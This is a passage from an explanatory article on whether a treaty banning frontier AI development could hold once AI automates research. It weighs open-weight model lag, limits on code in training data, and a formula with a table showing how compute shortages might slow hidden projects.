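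#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with enough chips can then run a copy without the developer's knowledge. Scher estimates that a group relying on openly available methods would be perhaps several months behind the leading companies, and the best open-weight models lag by a similar amount.

Open models trail the leading ones by several months, which is a long time at the recent pace of progress. The real gap might be larger, since companies use some models internally before releasing them. But the lag helps a ban only if the leading models can't yet do the research when the ban begins. If they can, an open model might be able to do it several months later, unless the ban also stops people from releasing weights.

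The draft treaty's supporters therefore want to halt development before AI can automate research. Scher suggests a treaty could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data, so that the model would be bad at programming. That might be harder to accept now that millions of people depend on AI for programming. The limit also wouldn't affect models people had already downloaded. Governments could ban the use of those models for research, but checking would be difficult, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

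Automation would make monitoring easier at known data centres, because inspecting everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a person all day. It would not help with hidden data centres.

#### Whether chips would still hold research back

A group with thousands of AI researchers might come up with ideas very quickly and then wait for chips to test them. Scher notes that experts disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research, and that nobody has settled the question publicly. A formula that economists often use shows why the answer matters so much:

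pace = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is the amount of thinking, by people or AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments, both as shares of what the field had before the ban. *ρ* (rho) measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. In the table, a hidden project has 1 percent of the compute the field had for experiments before the ban. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Thinking (*L*) | Pace if thinking replaces experiments badly (*ρ* = −1) | Pace if it replaces them well (*ρ* = 0.5) |
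|---|---|---|
| 1% of the old field | 1% | 1% |
| Equal to the old field | 2% | 30% |
| Ten times the old field | 2% | 266% |

If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, no amount of it raises the pace above 2 percent, and a limit on chips keeps working after AI takes over the research. If it is a good replacement, the hidden project could move faster than the whole field did before the ban.

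In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can replace compute. Their basic model suggested that they can do so fairly well, but the result reversed when it allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest models. Barnett's list gives some support to the first result, since people made many useful discoveries with little hardware. Gundlach and colleagues give more support to the second, because an idea that works only in large models needs a large test. But they studied human researchers, and AI might get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

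Most violators also couldn't reach the bottom row of the table. AI systems that do research need chips too, so a project with few chips couldn't do ten times as much thinking as the field did before the ban unless the models needed extremely little computing power. The industry has millions of AI chips, so even 1 percent would be tens of thousands. A government might hide that many, but a few believers with $500,000 couldn't buy them.

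For a small private group, automation would mostly make up for a shortage of people, but the shortage of chips would remain. A government with a secret data centre would gain more, because it could employ far fewer scientists, and scientists are one of the main ways such projects get exposed. Pasechnik could reveal the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme because it had needed him to run an institute.
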